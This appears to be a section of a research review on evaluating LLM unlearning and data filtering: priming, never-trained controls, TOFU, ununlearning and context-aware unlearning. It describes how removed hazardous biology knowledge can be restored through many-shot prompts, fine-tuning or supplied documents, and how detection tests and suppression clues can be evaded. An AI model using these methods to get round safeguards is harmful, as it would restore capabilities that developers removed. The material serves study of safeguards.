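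Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them robust to the examples. This suggests that the examples had raised the plain filtered models' scores at least a little. Any such gain is an estimate of how much priming can raise scores without stored knowledge. If the gain appeared mainly when the answer options were visible, the examples probably helped the models choose between options and did not provide knowledge of biology.

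A low score with 16 examples doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. The circuit-broken models had it, yet they scored lower than models without it. Circuit breaking scrambles a model's processing of any text on the forbidden subject, so the examples may have triggered the suppression. Using 16 examples from an unrelated subject would help test this explanation, and anyone could do so because EleutherAI has published the models.

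### Other gains without stored knowledge

Practice with multiple-choice questions also raised scores slightly. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models did badly only because the filter had removed too many multiple-choice questions from their training data. They fine-tuned the unfiltered model and one filtered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice items from MMLU's training data, after removing any that the list of terms flagged.

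| Model | Before practice | After practice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.55% | 45.62% | 2.07 points |
| Filtered | 33.87% | 35.83% | 1.96 points |

The gains are almost equal, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap between the models, and the unfiltered model's gain isn't evidence of recall. Both models had already seen many such questions in the last stage of their original training, and a model with less practice might gain more.

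O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach filtered models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers on the unwanted subject so that their content was wrong, and mixed the rewritten papers into the final stage of training. They expected scores to fall, but scores often rose with further training on these papers. False statements shouldn't teach a model correct answers. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions. Examples from the same domain in a prompt could plausibly have the same effect.

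Directly altering the filtered models' activations, with changes tuned on 32 other questions, also worked surprisingly well when the answer options were visible but failed when they were hidden. The researchers again suspect that the gain came from general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Testers who see a gain with visible options should therefore check whether it remains when the options are hidden.

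O'Brien and colleagues tested two models with 1.7 billion weights from another research group, one trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text and the other on unfiltered data. On average, versions of the filtered model were substantially more vulnerable to worked examples of harmful answers than versions of the unfiltered one. They propose that filtering can keep a model from learning precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but can't prevent a general willingness to comply. If so, a rise in compliance after many-shot prompting is weak evidence of which documents a model was trained on.

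### Subtracting the control's gain

A never-trained control lets a tester estimate how much of a gain could be recall. The tester gives both models the same questions and examples, and subtracts the control's gain from that of the suspect, the model under test:

$$G = (s_1 - s_0)_{\text{suspect}} - (s_1 - s_0)_{\text{control}}$$

Here $s_0$ is the score without examples and $s_1$ the score with them. With invented numbers:

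| Model | Without examples | With examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 29% | 43% | 14 points |
| Never-trained control | 35% | 42% | 7 points |

At most about 7 points of the suspect model's 14-point gain are evidence of recall. The true figure could be much lower. The suspect started 6 points below the control, much as the circuit-broken models did, so some of its gain may only reflect recovered general ability to answer biology questions. If the examples fully restored that ability, the 1-point difference between the final scores is the better measure.

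The calculation assumes that the control has nothing to recall. If the filter missed some of the material, part of the control's gain may also be recall. Subtracting the whole gain would then remove too much, and the 7 points would no longer be an upper limit. A model with partial knowledge can score between the unfiltered model and the more heavily filtered ones. With a very mild filter, which removed only about 1% of documents in the main stage and 2% in the final one, the resulting model scored 38.0% with visible options and 29.4% with hidden ones.

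The comparison also assumes that the examples would help both models equally if neither could recall the material. The strict filter removed a lot of ordinary biology, since only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged in the labelled tests were on the unwanted subject. A control that knows less general biology may benefit less from biology examples, which would make the suspect's larger gain look like recall. Unlearning can cause the opposite error, hiding recall, by damaging the suspect's ability to use examples.

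Giving the control the same suppression as the suspect would reduce the second problem. The published zero-shot scores allow this comparison. After circuit breaking, the unfiltered model scored 29.5% with visible options and the filtered models scored about 25%, which hints that the unfiltered model could still use some of its knowledge. The difference is only about twice its standard error, and it disappeared in the versions with adversarial training.

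Sampling error matters even more for the subtraction because it combines four scores. If their errors were independent, the standard error of $G$ on 868 questions would be about 3.3 points, so a difference of 7 points would be only slightly more than two standard errors. Comparing the models question by question should reduce the error. In the practice experiment, the same subtraction gave 2.07 minus 1.96, or 0.11 points, which is far too little to count as recall.

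### When no never-trained model exists

Training one of these 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 GPUs. Training a second copy of a leading model on filtered data would take far more, so most testers need a substitute.

Researchers usually use invented facts. The TOFU benchmark has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 authors whose biographies GPT-4 made up. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget some of them. The control is a model fine-tuned only on the other authors. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) describes this control as an approximation of ideal unlearning. It takes little compute because the original training doesn't have to be repeated. Peleg and colleagues tested ten ordinary models on 100 TOFU questions before any such fine-tuning, and none of the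 models got any right.

A tester could give both TOFU models the same examples about the remembered authors and then ask about the forgotten ones. The control's improvement would show how much a model can guess from patterns in the biographies. This may be considerable because a single model generated all of them.

A model learns TOFU facts in a short round of fine-tuning, whereas hazardous knowledge usually comes from its original training. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) makes this distinction between TOFU and the WMDP knowledge in Zephyr 7B. Facts learned briefly and recently may be easier to suppress, or to bring back, than facts that appeared in many training documents. A result on TOFU therefore doesn't show how priming would work on WMDP.

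In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) used continued pretraining to teach invented facts to small models, with at most 1.7 billion weights. They made controls by repeating the same training without the facts to be forgotten. When they rebuilt a control from the same data, the negative log-likelihood of individual facts typically shifted by up to 0.93, so a single control is only one sample of how a model never trained on those facts would behave.

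They also found that the wording of the questions matters. Some unlearned models closely matched the control on the phrasings used in training but still showed knowledge of the facts when the questions were reworded. On the new phrasings, the negative log-likelihood of the supposedly forgotten facts was on average 2.82 lower than that of facts the models had never learned. A tester should therefore prime and question the model with wordings that the developer didn't use for unlearning.

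Yang and Yeung's other test needs no retrained control. It compares the forgotten facts with invented facts of the same kind that nobody ever taught the model. For each fact, they calculate

$$\Delta = \text{NLL}_{\text{suspect}} - \text{NLL}_{\text{original}}$$

where the original model is the one from before any of the facts were planted. If $\Delta$ is clearly lower for the forgotten facts than for the never-taught ones, the suspect has kept some of them. In 45 trials, this test caught every model that had learned the planted facts and not been through any unlearning, and it wrongly rejected only one control. It was less reliable when the researchers deliberately suppressed the facts, catching 35 of 45 such models under one method. On TOFU it rejected every unlearned model, which Yang and Yeung treat as a limit of the method on that benchmark. An adversary could also beat it: by simply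 lowering the raw scores of the forbidden answers, they fooled their full set of such tests in 12 of 45 trials.

The same idea would work with priming. A tester could put identical examples before questions about forgotten facts and questions about never-taught facts, and treat the gain on the never-taught facts as the control's gain. This is harder with real hazardous knowledge, because an invented virus may look obviously fake to a model that knows the real ones.

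Peleg and colleagues tried to use a model's internal activations to predict how much it would recover when given examples in the prompt. They compared its activations on questions that name a subject with those on anonymised versions of the same questions. Across about 45 unlearned models, those with more scattered differences tended to recover less, but the correlation (−0.51) is too weak for this measure to replace a control.

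## Putting the removed knowledge into the prompt

A control model that was never trained on the removed knowledge shows how much worked examples can improve performance when there is nothing to recall. If the prompt supplies the missing knowledge, this model may do nearly as well as one that had it all along. Shumailov and colleagues use the term "ununlearning" for supplying, through the prompt, knowledge that a model has lost or never had. They argue that because users can do this, even perfect unlearning can't control what people do with a model.

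### The tiger, the cat and the zebra

Their tiger example defines three animals using six features. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A cat that is also big and striped is a tiger. Anything big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

Suppose a developer forbids all questions about tigers and completely removes the concept from a model. A user can still restore it by defining a tiger as a big striped cat. The developer could remove stripes as well, but the model would then get worse at reasoning about zebras, which the developer didn't intend to forbid.

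Write $M$ for the original model, $\hat{M}$ for the model after unlearning, $\hat{X}$ for the forbidden questions and $c$ for the text that the user adds. Ununlearning succeeds if

$$\hat{M}(c + \hat{X}) \approx M(\hat{X})$$

Better unlearning can't prevent this, because the definition works even on a model never trained on tigers, and no unlearning method could remove the knowledge more completely than that. Shumailov and colleagues argue from an example and report no experiments on how well real models use such a definition.

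How much the user has to explain in the prompt depends on what related knowledge the developer left in the model. If the developer had removed knowledge of cats as well as tigers, the user would have to describe a tiger by its ears, eyes, tail, size and stripes. Removing more knowledge makes it harder to put back, but also damages more of the model's harmless abilities.

Sometimes the model can rebuild a fact without the user's help. A model might forget that Titan orbits Saturn but still know that Titan is Saturn's largest moon. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this superficial unlearning. If $\mathcal{K}$ is everything the model knew, $U$ the set of facts it lost and $\mathcal{R}$ a set of rules of inference, then deep unlearning of a fact $k$ requires that $k$ no longer follows from what remains:

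$$\mathcal{K} \setminus U \;\nvdash_{\mathcal{R}}\; k$$

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) works backwards from the target fact to find which supporting facts to cut. It also criticises TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, for not testing whether a model can reconstruct the target from related knowledge.

Even when the prompt doesn't reveal the answer, a model may pass a priming test by deduction. Examples that encourage reasoning could lead it to infer Titan's planet from Titan's size ranking. The model would then be using other knowledge in its weights, even though the fact itself was gone. This counts against the developer only if the developer promised to remove the ability to answer the question, rather than just the fact.

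### Why a correct answer stops being evidence

A correct answer is evidence of stored knowledge only to the extent that a model without the knowledge would have got the question wrong. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{stored} \mid \text{correct})}{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{correct})} = \frac{P(\text{stored})}{P(\text{absent})} \times \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{stored})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{absent})}$$

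After five questions about music, a model that has stored which planet Titan orbits might name it 90% of the time, while a model that hasn't might guess right 25% of the time. A correct answer would then multiply the odds that the model has stored the fact by 3.6. If the prompt includes the fact that Titan orbits Saturn, both models might be right 98% of the time. This factor is then 1, so the tester learns nothing about the weights. A hint, such as a summary that names some of the characters in question, gives a factor between 1 and 3.6.

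### A thousand questions with and without the passage

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect on the models they had trained on filtered data. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the collection supplied with WMDP and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from them. Each question had to have a single answer that experts would know without reading the abstract. It also had to be hard for non-experts without the abstract and trivial for them with it. The closed-book prompt contained only the question and the options, while the open-book prompt also included the abstract.

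The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts but almost as well as the unfiltered model with them, so a model can answer questions about this material without having stored it. When the researchers also applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of the subject, the filtered models did badly even with the answer in the prompt. None of the defences held when the researchers both trained the models further and put the abstracts in the prompt.

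The filtered models remained slightly behind the unfiltered one in the open-book test. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model may perform best when it combines the passage with knowledge in its weights. The filter had also removed some ordinary biology, which could have made the abstracts harder to follow. The test was otherwise easy, and O'Brien and colleagues compare it to a search tool that always finds the right document and never returns anything noisy, misleading or contradictory.

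A model that fails even with the passage in its prompt has some problem other than missing knowledge, but the failure doesn't prove that the model contains suppressed knowledge. The filtered models with circuit breaking failed even with the passage, though they had learned little of the forbidden biology.

A model that fails without the passage and succeeds with it looks like it lacks the knowledge. But some developers might want to produce this pattern on purpose, and they can do so without training a new model on filtered data.

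### Training a model to forget a fact but use it when supplied

A developer may have to remove a copyrighted book from a model, but a user who owns the book may still want to paste in a chapter and ask about it. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) therefore treat success on an open-book test as something to preserve. They call their approach context-aware unlearning.

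They first checked how much of this ability existing methods destroy. They trained Gemma 2B and Qwen3 8B on the TOFU authors, then used these methods to make the models forget ten of them (5%). They asked about those ten with and without context. The context was the reference answer, word for word, so the model only had to repeat or rephrase it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked each reply right or wrong, and it agreed with a human on 97.5% of 120 sampled replies.

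The six unlearning methods tested on Gemma cut its score with context by 15.5% to 100%. After unlearning with RMU, Gemma replied to one question by repeating a single syllable, although the answer was in the prompt.

Peng and colleagues explain why. NPO, a gentler variant of gradient ascent, lowers the probability of the forgotten answer even when the model should copy it from the prompt. RMU distorts the model's internal representation of the forgotten text, so the model can't use that text as evidence. This supports the suspicion from the Harry Potter and WMDP tests that material from the forgotten subject can itself trigger the suppression.

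Most unlearning methods train a model to give worse answers on the forgotten material and keep its other answers unchanged. Context-aware unlearning also trains the model to keep its predictions close to those of the original model, given the same prompt, when that prompt contains the forgotten fact. The developer can add this aim to an existing method and can compute the original model's predictions once, before training.

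The table gives the share of correct answers about the forgotten authors. UNDIAL trains the model towards adjusted predictions on the forgotten text instead of penalising the original ones.

| Model and method | No context, ordinary | No context, context-aware | With context, ordinary | With context, context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, NPO | 19% | 25% | 81% | 98% |
| Gemma, RMU | 0% | 1% | 0% | 99% |
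| Gemma, UNDIAL | 39% | 38% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen, NPO | 14% | 20% | 84% | 95% |
| Qwen, RMU | 0% | 1% | 5% | 97% |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 38% | 39% | 97% | 98% |

With the new aim, RMU went from almost no correct answers with context to almost all of them, and still answered hardly anything without context. With NPO, the new aim weakened forgetting by six points on both models, the most the researchers allowed when they chose how heavily to weight it. UNDIAL had not forgotten much to begin with, and its score without context stayed above that of a model trained only on the other authors.

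The near-perfect scores somewhat overstate performance, because the training used the same facts and contexts as the test. Peng and colleagues also tried harder contexts on Gemma. When GPT-4o mini embedded the fact in a longer paragraph, context-aware RMU answered 60.5% of questions correctly, compared with 1% for ordinary RMU. When the prompt contained the correct sentence and five contradictory ones, the scores were 34.5% and 0.5%. Peng and colleagues don't report the original model's scores on these prompts, so some of the errors may come from the limits of a small model rather than damage from unlearning.

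Context-aware RMU removes a clue that testers could use to detect suppressed knowledge. A model unlearned with ordinary RMU fails the open-book test, which reveals the unlearning. A model unlearned with context-aware RMU fails without the passage and succeeds with it, just as a model trained on filtered data does. Peng and colleagues measure forgetting only by the model's answers to direct questions, so a tester would still need other evidence that the weights have lost the facts.

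### Whether it matters where the answer came from

People who want unlearning to remove training data have a clear reason to care about the source of an answer. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that imitate retraining without a specified set of data. If $\Theta'$ is the model after unlearning and $\Theta_R$ is a model trained from scratch on the remaining data, they require

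$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the distribution of models that the procedure produces, since training involves chance. Dist is a chosen measure of the difference between the two distributions, in either weights or behaviour, and $\tau$ is the largest difference allowed.

By this standard, it is acceptable for a model to answer correctly from information in the prompt, because the retrained model would do so too. Ordinary RMU falls short because, unlike a retrained model, it fails to use the context. A very low score on direct questions can also be a fault, since the retrained model might get some answers partly right. Yoon, Jun and No classify WMDP as a test of suppressed capability because it doesn't compare models with one retrained without a specified set of data.

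They also want the standard to cover skills. Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematical solutions without permission and later has to remove their influence. The model might refuse every question in that collection and still solve similar problems because of what it learned there. A test with only the original questions would miss this.

Removal and suppression can also be separate legal matters. As Bogen and colleagues point out, someone who asks a company to delete their data under the European right to erasure may not be asking it to stop a model from producing text about them. Whether that right extends to trained models is still in dispute. Removing every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data also doesn't guarantee that a model will be unable to draw something that looks like Spiderman.

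Someone worried about misuse has less reason to care whether the model remembered a dangerous answer or read it in the prompt, since the harm is the same. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* similarly focuses on the ability that the model exposes to its user, not the "underlying" one, when information has both harmless and harmful uses. Search tools make this a practical concern, because the model can fetch the missing text itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists online retrieval as a limit on what any safeguard built in during training can guarantee.

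The same model can therefore pass one test and fail the other. A model trained on filtered data comes close to meeting the removal standard, but it will answer forbidden questions if the prompt contains the right document. A circuit-broken model fails the removal standard if it learned the material, though it may be safer when users can only send prompts.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to prevent misuse must also filter the model's inputs and outputs. They expect these filters to be imperfect, partly because a request can be harmless in one context and harmful in another. A user may also split a forbidden task into parts that look innocent. Refusals can leak information too, since a user who is refused one particular recipe can infer that it is worth looking for.

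Still, keeping knowledge outside the model can help prevent misuse, because a developer can control who has access to it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could run a filtered model on its own servers and connect it to a database of sensitive material only for trusted users. This would not work if the model had already memorised the database. It also would not work if the company published the weights, since anyone with the documents could then put them in the prompt.

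### What someone with the text gains from the model

If dangerous information is easy to find with a search tool, a person could use the tool without the model. O'Brien and colleagues make this point in a footnote and expect the model to add little in such cases. The quantity at issue is

$$\text{gain} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{person, text, model}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{person, text})$$

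Their own test fits this reply. They told Claude to write questions that a non-expert with the abstract would find trivial. This instruction isn't a measurement on people, but if Claude followed it, the second probability should be close to 1 and the gain close to zero, however well the model does. The open-book result shows that a filtered model can read about the forbidden subject, but not that the model is much use to someone who already has the document.

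The reply is weaker when the text doesn't contain the answer. In the tiger example, the model fills in everything that follows from a tiger being a cat after the user supplies just one sentence. A user who knew nothing about cats would gain a lot from this. So would someone who has the right scientific papers but lacks the training to combine them, apply them to a new case or notice their own mistakes.

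Peng and colleagues include one small case of this kind. The context gave an author's first, middle and last names separately, and the question asked for the full name. The context-aware model combined them correctly. This shows that the model can go a step beyond the text, but not that the step is useful to the user, since most people could combine the names just as easily.

Filtering may protect better against this kind of use than the open-book scores suggest. Reasoning beyond a document takes background knowledge, and the filter removes some of that too, so the small gap between the filtered and unfiltered models could widen on questions that require an extra step of reasoning. But a stronger model might make up for the missing knowledge by working from general science, as the model in the example does with cats and stripes. Tests on O'Brien and colleagues' models can't settle this, because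 the models are small and were never trained to follow instructions.

An experiment with people could test this reply. Each participant would get the same documents and a harmless problem whose solution the documents don't state. Some would work alone, some with a filtered model and some with an unfiltered one. If people with the filtered model did no better than those working alone, the reply would hold for that kind of problem. If they did as well as people with the unfiltered model, and both groups beat those working alone, filtering would have offered no protection against anyone who had the documents.
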